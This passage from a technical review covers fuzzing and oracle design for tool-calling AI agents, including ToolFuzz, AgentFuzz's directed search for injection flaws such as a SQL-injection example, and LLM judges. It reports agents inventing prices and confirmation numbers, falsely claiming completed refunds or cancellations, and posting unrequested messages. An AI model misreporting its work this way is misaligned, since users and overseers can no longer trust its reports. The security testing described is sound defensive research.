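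Other studies check less. Rabanser and colleagues describe cleaning up the formatting and removing rewordings of fewer than ten characters, but they describe no check on meaning. One of their published examples rewords a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The new version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. In another example, from a stronger setting than the one used for their main results, a traveller's preference for leaving after 11 a.m. becomes a refusal to leave any earlier.

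Reading a sample of reworded requests by hand helps catch changes in meaning, but a small sample can miss them. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) read 50 of their 200 reworded requests and found no change in meaning, though the true rate of changed meaning could still be as high as about 6%. Scores fell by 8 to 19% on the reworded requests across nine models from 2024, but 70 to 90% of the errors were mismatched argument values. The agents often gave an acceptable value, such as "Miami, FL", that wasn't on the benchmark's list of correct answers. So even if a rewording keeps the intent, the list of correct answers may need to include other ways of writing the same value.

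A rewording can also add an instruction that nobody meant to test. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Qwen2.5-72B's rate of tool calls on graph tasks differed by 99 percentage points between the most and least favourable wordings of the prompt. The wordings contained different instructions about the output format. When they all ended with the same sentence instead, the difference disappeared. The difference fell from 69 points to 9 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but rose from 10 to 21 for Qwen3-8B. The format instructions therefore caused most of the apparent sensitivity to phrasing in the first two models.

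A simple program can catch some changes without a judge. *QO-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for searching event records, required its rewordings to copy every date, name and stock symbol exactly, and then had a person screen them. Performance hardly changed on the 90 reworded questions. But this rule would reject the request about the train ticket and "my lunch", because it never mentions 50 euros. It would also accept "Send Maria 50 euros by Friday", which keeps the name, amount and day but also allows payment on Thursday. The check works best on values that the agent should copy, such as account numbers. For amounts and dates that the agent has to work out, a tester could have several judges compare the complete set of intended arguments, and then review by hand the rewordings that exposed errors.

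### Combinations of arguments

Each *TAI3* cell concerns one argument, and the fuzzer doesn't systematically combine classes across arguments. It can therefore miss errors that occur only when two conditions hold at once. For example, an agent might handle "Send Maria 12 euros on Friday" and "Send Maria 50 euros on the 4th", but swap the numbers in "Send Maria 12 euros on the 4th".

The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly. The bill-payment tool has five arguments with five classes each, so it has 25 cells but 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. Combinatorial testing instead covers every pair of classes, or every group of three, with a set of tests called a covering array. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* cites studies by the US standards institute NIST which found that most software faults depend on at most three parameters. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics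 for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with two parameters of three values and two of two values. Nine tests cover all the permitted pairs, compared with 36 full combinations before any restrictions.

For the valid classes of `transfer_funds`, four requests are enough:

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Whole euros | Weekday | "Send Maria 50 euros on Friday" |
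| Name | Euros and cents | Calendar date | "Send Maria 49.90 euros on 4 December" |
| Identifier | Whole euros | Calendar date | "Send 50 euros to AC-2041 on 4 December" |
| Identifier | Euros and cents | Weekday | "Send 49.90 euros to AC-2041 on Friday" |

Every pair of classes appears once, and the fuzzer can reword these requests like any others. Invalid values are best added one at a time. If a request has both a negative amount and a past date, the agent may reject it for the amount, and the tester learns nothing about how it handles the date.

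It is still unclear whether language models' errors also depend on so few parameters. Zheng and colleagues found indirect evidence that combinations matter when they paired changes at different stages, such as a distracting request with a vaguer tool description. With medium-strength changes, the average success rate was 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the more harmful change in each pair alone. But two harmful changes would normally do more damage than one even if they didn't interact. If their effects were independent, the expected success rate would be roughly 55%, the product of the average rates for the two changes, so there is some sign of interaction. With the strongest changes, the same calculation gives 21%, close to the observed 20%. None of these tests combined argument values, so the case for doing so with agents still rests mainly on experience with ordinary software.

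*STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing language-model applications, uses a combinatorial method as a baseline, covering groups of four features because there were too many full combinations. Adaptive random testing needs no list of combinations. The tester generates several candidate requests, measures how far each is from the requests already run, and runs the most distant one. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon and Feldt (2025) adapted this method to prompt templates, also took earlier results into account, and found failures with fewer tests. In a practitioner's blog post, *Testing Tool-Calling LLMs with Adaptive Random Inputs*, khaledea applies the method directly to tool calls.

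Yoon and Feldt measured the distance between tests by comparing their text, which spreads the tests across different wordings but not necessarily different meanings. By that measure, "my lunch" and "our lunch" are nearly the same request. For tool-calling agents, a tester could instead measure distance by the intended arguments and their classes, which are already in the partition table.

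## Deciding whether the agent's behaviour was wrong

After each run, the fuzzer needs an oracle to decide whether the agent failed. Checking only for crashes would miss some failures. In a July 2026 article on testing agents, the software company Red Hat describes an update that makes an agent search the web whenever a user says "Hello", even though the code has no bug and all its unit tests pass.

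Comparing the run with a correct answer is difficult too, because a request may have several correct answers. Suppose the user writes "Send Maria 50 euros and Aisha 20 euros on Friday", and both are in the address book. The agent needs two lookups and two transfers, and each lookup has to come before its transfer, so six orders are correct.

Judging whether an agent's behaviour was wrong is an example of what testers call the oracle problem. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a system's expected output may be unknown, ambiguous or impractical to obtain. Fuzzing makes the problem worse because nobody can write out the correct calls for thousands of generated requests by hand.

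### Six kinds of oracle

The table lists six kinds of oracle, roughly from firmest to weakest. An oracle is firm if the runs it flags are nearly always real failures.

| Oracle | Check for "Send Maria 50 euros on Friday" | A failure that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | No tool call crashes or times out | The agent sends 500 euros |
| Argument and schema checks | `amount` is a positive number, `date` isn't in the past, and `account_id` is "AC-" followed by four digits | The agent pays the wrong contact |
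| Final state | The bank's records contain one new payment, of 50 euros to AC-2041 on 2026-12-04, and no other change | The agent makes the right payment but tells the user it will arrive on Thursday |
| Trace rules | Every `account_id` that the agent pays appears earlier in the request or in a lookup's result | The agent sends 500 euros to the right account |
| Metamorphic relations | Rewording the request leaves the payment unchanged, and replacing 50 with 60 changes only the amount | The agent always takes "Friday" to mean 11 December |
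| Language model as judge | A model reads the request and the trace, and decides whether the agent did what the user asked | Any mistake that the judge overlooks |

A harness can apply the first two checks to every run, because they don't depend on what the user wanted. For the same reason, they can't detect a well-formed call that does the wrong thing. An exception doesn't always mean that the agent failed, because the user still gets the right result if the agent corrects its arguments and the next call succeeds.

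A final-state check specifies the goal, but not how the agent should reach it. All six orderings for the two payments leave the same records, so they all pass. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) uses such checks for agents that handle meetings, travel, customer support and online orders. A flight booking passes if the reservation has the status "confirmed" and the right passenger. These checks need no language model and always give the same result for the same records.

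The final records can be right even if the agent broke rules during the run. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined runs that had passed τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that checks the final state. They used GPT-5 as a judge, and it found at least one violation in 27 to 78% of the successful runs, depending on the model and the domain. Some agents had invented prices or confirmation numbers. On retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 had a higher success rate than Kimi K2 Thinking (68% against 61%), but the order reversed when only runs without violations counted (16% against 27%). The final-state checks also rejected some legitimate solutions that the benchmark's designers hadn't foreseen.

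Trace rules can detect some of these violations, but only the kinds their author thought of. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk and edited correct traces to contain one known mistake each, with 50 traces for each of six types of mistake. A program with eight rules caught every mistake of four types and none of the other two, which were fetching the order again instead of the refund policy and adding an invented promise to the reply. Mohammadi then wrote a rule requiring the tools to be called in a set order. It caught all 50 cases of fetching the order again, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the eight rules had passed. Some of those may have been real errors, since the eight rules don't check for that mistake, but a strict order will also reject harmless variations.

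The same thing happens when a program compares a trace with a single reference sequence. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) scores sequences by comparing the tool names at each position. If the reference for the two payments is lookup, transfer, lookup, transfer, an agent that does both lookups first matches at only two of the four positions and scores 50%, although both payments are right. Red Hat's method avoids this by comparing the set of tools called with an expected set, which is empty for "Hello", but it doesn't detect a transfer made before its lookup.

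### Relations between runs

A metamorphic relation states how the outputs of two or more runs should relate when their inputs differ in a known way. The tester can check it without knowing the correct output for any single input. According to the survey, Chen proposed the idea for programs whose correct output is hard to determine. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) writes such a relation as an implication: if one relation holds between the inputs, another must hold between the outputs.

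For the banking assistant, let f(x) be the `transfer_funds` call that the agent makes after request x. Two useful relations are:

- **The call must stay the same.** If x′ is a rewording of x with the same meaning, then f(x′) = f(x). The earlier rewording "Maria gets fifty euros from me this Friday" is an example.
- **The call must change.** If x′ is x with 50 replaced by 60, then f(x′) is f(x) with `amount=60` instead of `amount=50`. The account and the date must stay the same.

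A fuzzer should use both. An agent that always sends 50 euros, whatever the user asks for, satisfies the rewording relation but violates the one about the amount.

Gupta compares final states instead of tool calls, so an agent can take a different route after a reworded request and still pass. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 96.9% of its runs with the original wording and 88.1% with the strongest changes, which included irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request. The benchmark covered only 20 tasks and models from 2024, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

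A violated relation also doesn't show which of the two runs was wrong, or whether the change in wording caused the difference. The agent may have behaved differently by chance, so the tester should repeat both requests. If the rewording changed the meaning, as with "our lunch" in the earlier example, the relation did not apply.

### How ToolFuzz finds failures

ToolFuzz, the fuzzer by Milev and colleagues, combines several of these oracles to find errors in a tool's documentation. One branch checks for runtime errors and the other for wrong answers.

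The runtime branch starts from the tool and works back to the user:

1. The fuzzer generates arguments, partly from Faker, a library of made-up data, and finds some that break the tool.
2. As a check, it instructs the agent to call the tool with exactly those arguments.
3. A language model reads the tool's documentation and the bad arguments, and writes a request that a user might make and that would lead to such a call.
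4. The agent receives the request. If the tool fails, the fuzzer records an error.

For the banking assistant, the fuzzer might find that `amount=0.001` crashes the payment code. The model could then write "Send Maria a tenth of a cent on Friday". The exception is the oracle, so Milev and colleagues report no false positives for this branch.

The branch for wrong answers has no exception to rely on and uses a metamorphic relation instead. A language model writes a template with gaps, such as a question about a [venue] in a [city], and fills each gap with synonyms. The venue might be "libraries" or "public libraries", and the city "SF" or "San Francisco". The agent answers every version, and ToolFuzz applies three checks to the whole set:

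- **Tool inputs:** are the arguments exactly the same for every version?
- **Tool outputs:** are the tool's responses exactly the same?
- **Plausibility:** does the agent's answer resemble the expected one? To get an expected answer, a language model answers the requests itself and the fuzzer takes the majority answer. A model then rates the similarity from 1 to 10, with 5 as the threshold.

ToolFuzz flags the set only if it fails all three checks. The plausibility check suits questions about public facts. It would be of little use for the banking assistant, because a model without access to the bank can't check Maria's account number.

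### What ToolFuzz found

Milev and colleagues tested 32 tools from LangChain, a library for building agents, and 35 tools that they built themselves. Of those 35, 33 were for runtime errors and only two for wrong answers. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. In the baselines, GPT-4o wrote test requests from either the documentation alone or the documentation and the source code, and another model judged the answers without an expected answer to compare them with.

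For runtime errors, the three methods found similar numbers of distinct errors:

| Method | Prompts tested | Prompts that caused an error | Distinct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 999 | 41 |
| Baseline with documentation | 28,824 | 11,326 | 38 |
| Baseline with documentation and source code | 20,440 | 6,939 | 42 |

ToolFuzz's advantage was therefore that it needed only about a ninth to a sixth as many prompts as the baselines. This comparison is incomplete, because the baselines may have found most of their errors early and then repeated them. It also leaves out any calls that the fuzzer made directly to the tools, although those take little compute because they don't need a model.

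For wrong answers, Milev and colleagues read every flagged prompt to see whether the agent had really made a mistake. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged cases that turn out not to be failures:

false discovery rate = false positives / (false positives + true positives)

| Method | Prompts tested | True positives | False positives | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | 2,521 | 622 | 534 | 46% |
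| Baseline with documentation | 7,308 | 11 | 113 | 91% |
| Baseline with documentation and source code | 9,701 | 15 | 163 | 92% |

ToolFuzz did far better here, but nearly half of its reports were false alarms, so a person would have to check them all. The false discovery rate also doesn't measure how many failures the fuzzer missed, because nobody read the prompts it didn't flag. The count of 622 prompts may overstate the number of separate faults, because ToolFuzz flags whole sets of synonymous requests, and one gap in the documentation can make every request in a set fail.

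The abstract states that ToolFuzz identifies "20x more erroneous inputs" than the baselines, a figure unchanged in the latest version (11 March 2025). This understates the result for wrong answers, where ToolFuzz had 57 times as many true positives as one baseline, 41 times as many as the other, and 24 times as many as both together. The claim is false for runtime errors, where both baselines produced many more erroneous prompts than ToolFuzz. *PALADIN* (2025), a later paper on recovering from tool failures, applies the figure to all 32 LangChain tools and 35 purpose-built tools, although only two of the purpose-built tools were for testing wrong answers.

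Some failures have a clear cause. One request was for cancer papers from 2020 that used RNA technology. The agent searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for "cancer RNA technology 2020" and got a paper from September 2024. PubMed has a special syntax for dates, which the tool's documentation didn't mention. After Milev and colleagues documented it, the agent wrote a correct query and found a paper from 2020.

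They also had a language model rewrite the documentation using the failures that ToolFuzz had found. To see whether the failures helped, they compared this with rewriting the documentation without them. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed, with the better result where they tried two ways of rewriting without the failures:

| Tools | Original documentation | Rewritten without the failures | Rewritten with the failures |
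|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 21.5% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
| File management | 22.2% | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| GitHub | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.8% |

The total gains were 6 to 11 percentage points, but part of each came from having GPT-4o rewrite the text. The failures added about 5 points for the terminal, 1.5 for file management and 4 for GitHub. The GitHub benchmark has only 54 tasks, so 4 points is about two tasks at most.

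### False alarms and consistent errors

Exact matching raises false alarms because different strings can mean the same thing. In one of ToolFuzz's examples, five versions of a request asked for the driving distance from Paris to Lyon. Some led to the argument "Paris" and others to "Paris, France". The input check counted these as different, but the tool returned the same distance for both. Only "City of Paris" produced a different distance. The two distances were about 465 km, which is correct, and 939 km.

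The banking assistant would have the same problem if it looked up "Maria" after one request and "Maria Keller" after another. Comparing the arguments of `transfer_funds` is safer, because both lookups lead to AC-2041. The harness should also convert dates and numbers to a standard form, so that 50 and 50.0 count as equal. Free text, such as a payment reference, has no standard form, so a tester may need a model to compare meanings.

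Exact matching of outputs is also unreliable because a search tool may return different results a minute later, even if the agent sends the same query. This is partly why ToolFuzz requires all three checks to fail.

ToolFuzz flags a set of rewordings only when the input, output and plausibility checks all fail, which makes consistent errors harder to catch. If the agent always takes "Friday" to mean 11 December, every rewording leads to the same wrong payment, and the input and output checks pass. Milev and colleagues recognise that such errors escape these two checks, and present the plausibility check partly as a remedy. But a set with matching inputs and outputs passes however implausible the answer is, so the plausibility check can remove false alarms but can't catch consistent errors. Gupta's relation has the same gap in its formal definition, which also counts two runs as agreeing when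 both miss the goal.

Well-chosen pairs of requests can expose some errors that an agent makes consistently. If Friday is 4 December, "Send Maria 50 euros on Friday" and "Send Maria 50 euros on 4 December" should lead to the same payment, but only the first requires the agent to work out a date. An agent that gets Fridays wrong will schedule the two payments for different days. It would schedule them for the same day if the second request only changed "send" to "transfer", so that pair would not reveal the error.

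### Language models as judges

A language model can judge any trace, even if nobody has written down the goal, but it needs to see the relevant steps. Mohammadi gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model only the user's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of mistake that left the reply unchanged, the model flagged between 34% and 76% of cases, depending on the type. It flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often, since the text it saw was identical, so it could not tell the two apart. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these mistakes and none of 100 correct runs.

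That judge still missed 41 of 50 invented promises in the agent's replies. In one case the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the trace. A smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 traces, so it caught 99% of the mistakes but didn't distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. Both are small models from 2024, and a frontier model would probably do better. But any judge can look good if the tester tries it only on failures, so the test set should include correct runs too.

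Judges also tend to accept an agent's false claims of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs in which the agent reported success but the database showed otherwise, as when an airline agent confirms a refund that was never made. These made up 36% of the failures on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Advani scored five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by the probability that they rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.64, when the agent's closing message was removed, but scored 0.58 when it was included. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on new tasks, though it needs labelled examples from the same kind of work.

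Other studies report better results. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the policy, the correct solution and the whole trace, and people confirmed 89% of 150 randomly sampled assessments. That figure doesn't account for errors GPT-5 missed. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority of three experts in 86% of cases. Advani's test was harder because it concentrated on failures that look like successes. A fuzzer that searches for subtle mistakes will produce more of these failures than an ordinary benchmark does.

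Newer models still make many errors when judging long traces. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges on long computer-use tasks and reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successful runs and its accuracy on failed runs. GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it answered directly and 80.9% when it worked as an agent in OpenAI's Codex software. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.0%, and in one case it accepted a run in which the agent had posted an unrequested message to an all-staff channel.

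The false discovery rate from such a judge depends heavily on how often the agent fails. Suppose the judge correctly classifies 81% of failed runs and 81% of successful ones, and the fuzzer makes 1,000 runs. If half of them fail, the judge flags 405 real failures and 95 successes, for a false discovery rate of 19%. If only 50 fail, it flags about 40 real failures and 180 successes, for a rate of 82%. As agents improve, a larger share of the judge's flags are therefore false alarms. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) also found that misjudging 10 to 15% of traces can substantially change the rankings of agents.

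Giving the judge a correct solution doesn't always help. Verma and colleagues compared six judges with their rule-based scorer on the tool calls that five models wrote for 3,808 tasks, each worded at three levels of difficulty. Without a reference solution, the judges' agreement with the scorer on hard requests was mostly between 77% and 82%, and larger judge models did little better than smaller ones. Adding the reference lowered agreement by 3.9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 for GPT-5.4, because both penalised sequences that differed from the reference but worked equally well. Gemini's agreement was about the same when the reference came from an unrelated task, which suggests it compared the calls with whatever reference it had instead of checking them against the request.

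The rule-based scorer isn't fully reliable either. It penalises extra arguments even when the schema allows them, and on this measure a human reader agreed with it only 82.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement between the judges and the scorer may therefore come from the scorer's errors.

A judge can also read the right step and miss a wrong value in it. *BabelJudge* (2026) calls this argument blindness and tests for it by corrupting arguments in a trace. A judge with this weakness might accept a payment of 500 euros instead of 50. If the fuzzer has a record of the intended arguments, as *TAI3* does, a program can compare the numbers more reliably than the judge. The tester can use the judge for questions that a program can't easily answer, such as whether the agent's reply is true or whether the agent had good reason to ask for more information.

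Judges are even less consistent about where a run went wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the failing step, if any, in 40 traces, ten of which had no failure. Its labels matched GPT-5.5's exactly in 19 traces, but GPT-6 Astra's in only 8 and GPT-6.1 Sol's in 6. A fuzzer that groups failures by the step a judge labels could therefore produce quite different groups with a different judge.

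The judge's accuracy can also change when the agent does. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had three models, including GPT-6 Sol, judge code changes by 35 agents on the same set of tasks. On the same task, the judges were more likely to accept a failed change if it came from an agent with a higher overall success rate. The correlation for GPT-6 Sol was 0.87. The study covers coding agents built on one common framework and doesn't establish the cause, but better agents may make more convincing mistakes. A tester who switches to a stronger agent should check the judge again on a sample of the new agent's traces, because a drop in reported failures could partly come from the judge missing more of them.

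## Using execution traces to choose the next input

Most runs of an agent produce no failure, but their traces can still help a fuzzer choose what to try next. AFL uses code coverage to choose inputs, but coverage reveals little about an agent. Fuzzers for agents often compare the trace with a target instead, such as a piece of code for the agent to run or a series of tools for it to call. Testers call this directed fuzzing.

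*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a detailed example of using execution traces to choose the next input. AgentFuzz looks for security flaws rather than wrong tool calls. It targets places where text from a user's request reaches an operation that could do damage, such as running code, querying a database or fetching a web address. A tester could use the same search to reach less dangerous code, such as a rarely used branch of a payment tool.

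Code that handles a model's output is a sensible target because developers often test it lightly. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this code the existing tests of 10 popular agents ran. The tests ran an average of 44% of its lines and 41% of its branches, though line coverage ranged from 5% to 93% across agents. On average, this code made up 22% of an agent's lines but 32% of its branches, so it branches more often than the rest of the agent's code.

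### From function names to a request

Suppose the bank gives its assistant a third tool, which searches past payments:

```
def search_payments(query):
    if "ref:" in query:
        reference = query.split(":")[1]
        return db.execute("SELECT * FROM payments WHERE ref = '"
                          + reference + "'")
    return text_search(query)
```

If the query contains "ref:", the tool copies the text after the colon straight into a database command. This is unsafe, because the user's text could then change what the command does. AgentFuzz would search for the flaw in five steps:

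1. It scans the agent's source code for calls to any function on a fixed list of dangerous operations, and finds `execute`. It treats each such call as a separate site with its own search.
2. It follows the calls backwards from the site until it finds no more callers. This gives the call chain `search_payments → execute`.
3. A language model infers from the names in the chain what the code is for, and writes a starting request such as "Search my payments for rent". A site with several call chains gets one request for each.
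4. The agent runs each request, and AgentFuzz records which functions ran and scores the result.
5. AgentFuzz changes the request with the highest score, runs the new version and adds it to the pool. It repeats this step until a test value from the request reaches the dangerous operation or five minutes have passed.

The third step relies on developers naming functions after their purpose. They usually do, partly because the agent's own model needs informative names to choose the right tool. If the bank had called its tool `handler_2`, the fuzzer would have had much less information about the tool's purpose.

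### Scoring a run

AgentFuzz gives each request the score

F = αS + βD − P, where D = x^(−k) and P = γS_f + ηC_f

The terms are:

- **S, the semantic score**, runs from 0 to 10. A language model compares the names of the functions that ran with the names in the target's call chain. It gives 10 for a full match and 0 if they are unrelated.
- **D, the distance score**, depends on x, the shortest distance from any function call in the trace to the target. AgentFuzz measures x in the control-flow graph, a map of the orders in which a program's instructions can run. The exponent k sets how quickly D falls as the distance grows.
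- **P, the penalty**, keeps the fuzzer from choosing the same request again and again. S_f is the number of times it has already chosen this request, and C_f is the number of times it has chosen the request's call chain.
- **α, β, γ and η** are weights. The published settings are α = β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, η = 0.1 and k = 1. Liu and colleagues chose them using some of the same agents on which they later evaluated AgentFuzz.

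The semantic and distance scores have equal weights, but the semantic score has far more influence because it can reach 10. The distance score is at most 1 when x is 1 or more. Take two requests that the fuzzer hasn't chosen before:

| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic score S | 8 | 5 |
| Distance x | Infinite | 1 |
| Distance score D | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.0 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.0 |

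AgentFuzz chooses A, although B came within one step of the target. Going from an infinite distance to a distance of 1 adds only 0.5 to F, the same as one extra point from the language model. The penalty lowers A's score by 0.3 each time the fuzzer chooses A, so after four choices A's score is 2.8 and B is ahead, provided that B belongs to a different call chain.

Distance can be unreliable because agents often look up tools by name at run time, so analyzing the source code can't show which function a call will reach. If a function in the trace is missing from the graph, AgentFuzz treats its distance as infinite. In an example from the paper, all four requests in a pool had a distance score of 0, though one was clearly closer to the target in meaning.

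TrustProbe, a later fuzzer for the skill files that agents load, gives distance more influence. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the structure of the score but replace the distance term with 10(1 + d)^(−k), where d is the number of calls between the trace and the target. This term also runs from 0 to 10 but, unlike x^(−k), it is defined at 0. All the weights are 1 by default. With d = 1 for request B, A would score 8 and B would score 5 + 5 = 10, so TrustProbe would choose B.

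### Changing the purpose or the data

Once AgentFuzz has chosen a request, it can change either the task or the data in the request. It changes the task when the agent called the wrong tool. If "Find Maria's rent" makes the banking assistant call `find_contact`, a language model might rewrite the request as "Search my past payments for rent". The model's ongoing conversation includes the earlier versions, their traces and their scores, so it can build on changes that helped.

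The second kind of change is for runs in which the agent called the right tool with a value that didn't lead to the target. "Search my payments for rent" produces the call `search_payments(query="rent")`, but the unsafe line runs only if the query contains "ref:". AgentFuzz handles this in four steps:

1. It compares the trace with the path to the target and finds the first condition that the run didn't meet, `"ref:" in query`.
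2. It runs the function on the actual value, "rent", while also recording how each variable depends on `query`. This turns the condition into a constraint on the argument.
3. It passes the constraint to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. To place a test value after the colon as well, Z3 might return "ref:test".
4. It looks for the longest piece of text that the old argument and the request have in common. This is "rent", so AgentFuzz replaces it and gets "Search my payments for ref:test".

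If a function has several arguments, AgentFuzz first lets Z3 change only one and keeps the others at their actual values. If Z3 finds no solution, AgentFuzz lets it change more of them. This is much more precise than using a model to predict the values, and it avoids searching through thousands of random ones.

The matching in the last step works for arguments that the agent copies from the request, such as search terms and account numbers, but not for values that the agent has to work out. In "Send Maria 50 euros on Friday", the date argument is "2026-12-04". The only text it shares with the request is the "0" in "50", so a fuzzer using plain substring matching would change the amount instead of the date.

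A language model decides which kind of change to make to the request. It receives the last condition that the run reached on the way to the target, the values of that condition's variables, and the request's scores. If the trace doesn't overlap at all with the path to the target, AgentFuzz favours changing the request's purpose, since the agent probably called the wrong tool.

AgentFuzz can change a request's purpose freely because its oracle only checks whether a test value reaches the dangerous operation. A fuzzer that looks for wrong tool calls would also have to update the expected call whenever it changed the purpose.

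### What AgentFuzz found

Liu and colleagues tested 20 open-source agents with GPT-4o running both the agents and the fuzzer. AgentFuzz identified 828 sites and reported vulnerabilities at 34 of them, in 14 agents. Liu and colleagues checked all 34 by hand and found no false alarms. The tests took 69 hours in total and used an average of 0.69 million tokens per agent, which cost at most $6.90 at January 2025 prices.

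The paper reports an average of 121.8 minutes to find a vulnerability. This is the total time divided by 34, so it includes the time spent on all the sites where AgentFuzz found nothing. AgentFuzz searched each site for at most five minutes.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran LLMSmith, which reports a vulnerability whenever the source code seems to contain a path from user input to a dangerous operation. Only 10 of its 342 reports were correct. Running the agent and watching the operation removed the false alarms, a clear advantage of fuzzing over analysing the source code alone. LLMSmith also missed 25 vulnerabilities, but 16 of these involved functions that weren't on its shorter list of dangerous operations, so a longer list might have found many of them without fuzzing.

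AgentFuzz found 34 of the 35 vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues knew about, a recall of 97%. They describe the 35 as everything that AgentFuzz and LLMSmith found between them, so a vulnerability that both tools missed wouldn't lower either tool's recall. However, all 10 of LLMSmith's correct reports were also among AgentFuzz's 34, which leaves one vulnerability unaccounted for. It is probably the one that Liu and colleagues found by hand when they examined 83 randomly chosen sites that AgentFuzz had not flagged.

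That sample gives a better estimate of the true recall. If one in 83 of the 794 passed sites is vulnerable, AgentFuzz missed about ten vulnerabilities and its recall was about 78%. This estimate rests on a single case, so the true figure could be well above or below 78%.

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of AgentFuzz to see how much each contributed:

| Version of AgentFuzz | Vulnerabilities found |
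|---|---|
| Complete | 34 |
| Without the semantic score | 27 |
| Without scheduling (requests chosen at random) | 26 |
| Without mutation | 25 |
| Without generated starting requests (standard test inputs instead) | 19 |

AgentFuzz's starting requests exposed 25 of the 34 vulnerabilities without any mutation, so mutation guided by traces added only nine. Wang and colleagues found a similar split when they tested TrustProbe on 11 newer agents. The starting inputs produced 75 of the 104 findings, and mutation produced the other 29. When they replaced the starting inputs with a generic template, the total fell to 46. As with the coding agents that wrote generators for Java libraries, a good understanding of the target at the start leaves less for the search to find.

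For the vulnerabilities that needed a search, the choice of which request to mutate mattered. Mutating randomly chosen requests found only one more vulnerability than not mutating at all. TrustProbe's mutation stage found 9 vulnerabilities when it chose requests at random and 29 when it used the full score to choose them.

The distance score seems to contribute little by itself. Without the semantic score, AgentFuzz chose requests by distance and found 27 vulnerabilities, compared with 26 when it chose randomly. The corresponding numbers for TrustProbe's mutation stage were 11 and 9. Neither study removed the distance score while keeping the semantic score, so it is unclear whether a fuzzer needs the distance score. This would be useful to test, because measuring distance requires a detailed analysis of the agent's code.

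AgentFuzz has done less well on newer agents. Wang and colleagues ran it for about 57 hours on four agents from 2026, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, and it produced no confirmed findings. They were looking for flaws that an agent reaches through its skill files, but AgentFuzz generates only user requests, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. Still, its 34 findings came from tests with agents and a model from 2024, and its success rate on current ones may be much lower.

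The general approach also works for other kinds of target. The 2026 paper *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, which uses directed fuzzing to find requests that make an agent consume excessive resources. AgentDoS found 36 such vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 agents.

### Repairing a request to follow a sequence of tools

The vulnerability that AgentFuzz missed in the random sample took two messages to trigger. The agent stored text from the first message and used it in a dangerous operation only after the second. A similar delay can occur within a single request if one tool saves a file and another reads it later. *ChainFuzzer* looks for these cases by targeting a sequence of tools instead of a single function.

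The method starts from tools that contain a dangerous operation and works backwards to find other tools that could supply their input. One tool may return a value that the next accepts as an argument, as `find_contact` does for `transfer_funds`, or it may write to a file or database that the next tool reads. Matching inputs and outputs in this way produces many sequences that don't make sense as a task, so a language model discards them. In a check of 200 of the remaining sequences, 183 had every link correct.

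The fuzzer must next get the agent to follow the sequence. A language model writes a step-by-step request, the agent runs it, and a model compares the trace with the target sequence to find out why they differ. The cause might be a file that didn't exist yet, a value in the wrong format or a tool that the agent skipped. The fuzzer then edits only the part of the request that caused the problem. It accepts the request once the agent has followed the whole sequence five times in a row.

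Suppose the target is `find_contact → transfer_funds`:

1. The first request is "Send 50 euros to Maria, account AC-2041, on Friday".
2. The trace contains only `transfer_funds`, because the user has already supplied the account identifier.
3. The comparison shows that the lookup is missing and that the identifier should have come from its result.
4. The repaired request is "Look up Maria in my contacts and send 50 euros to the account you find, on Friday".

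*ChainFuzzer* measured the effect of these repairs on the same 200 sequences, ten from each of 20 agents. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, and GPT-4o wrote and repaired the requests:

| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that followed the target sequence (10 per request) | 541 of 2,000 (27.05%) | 1,909 of 2,000 (95.45%) |
| Requests that succeeded five times in a row | 19 of 200 (9.5%) | 185 of 200 (92.5%) |

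The first row, which the paper calls reachability, counts individual runs, not sequences. If every repaired request had the same 95.45% chance of success, only about 79% of them would succeed five times in a row. In fact, 92.5% did, so the failures must come mostly from a few requests that fail often. Across all 2,388 candidate sequences, the fuzzer obtained a stable request for 2,213 (92.7%), close to the 92.5% in the sample.

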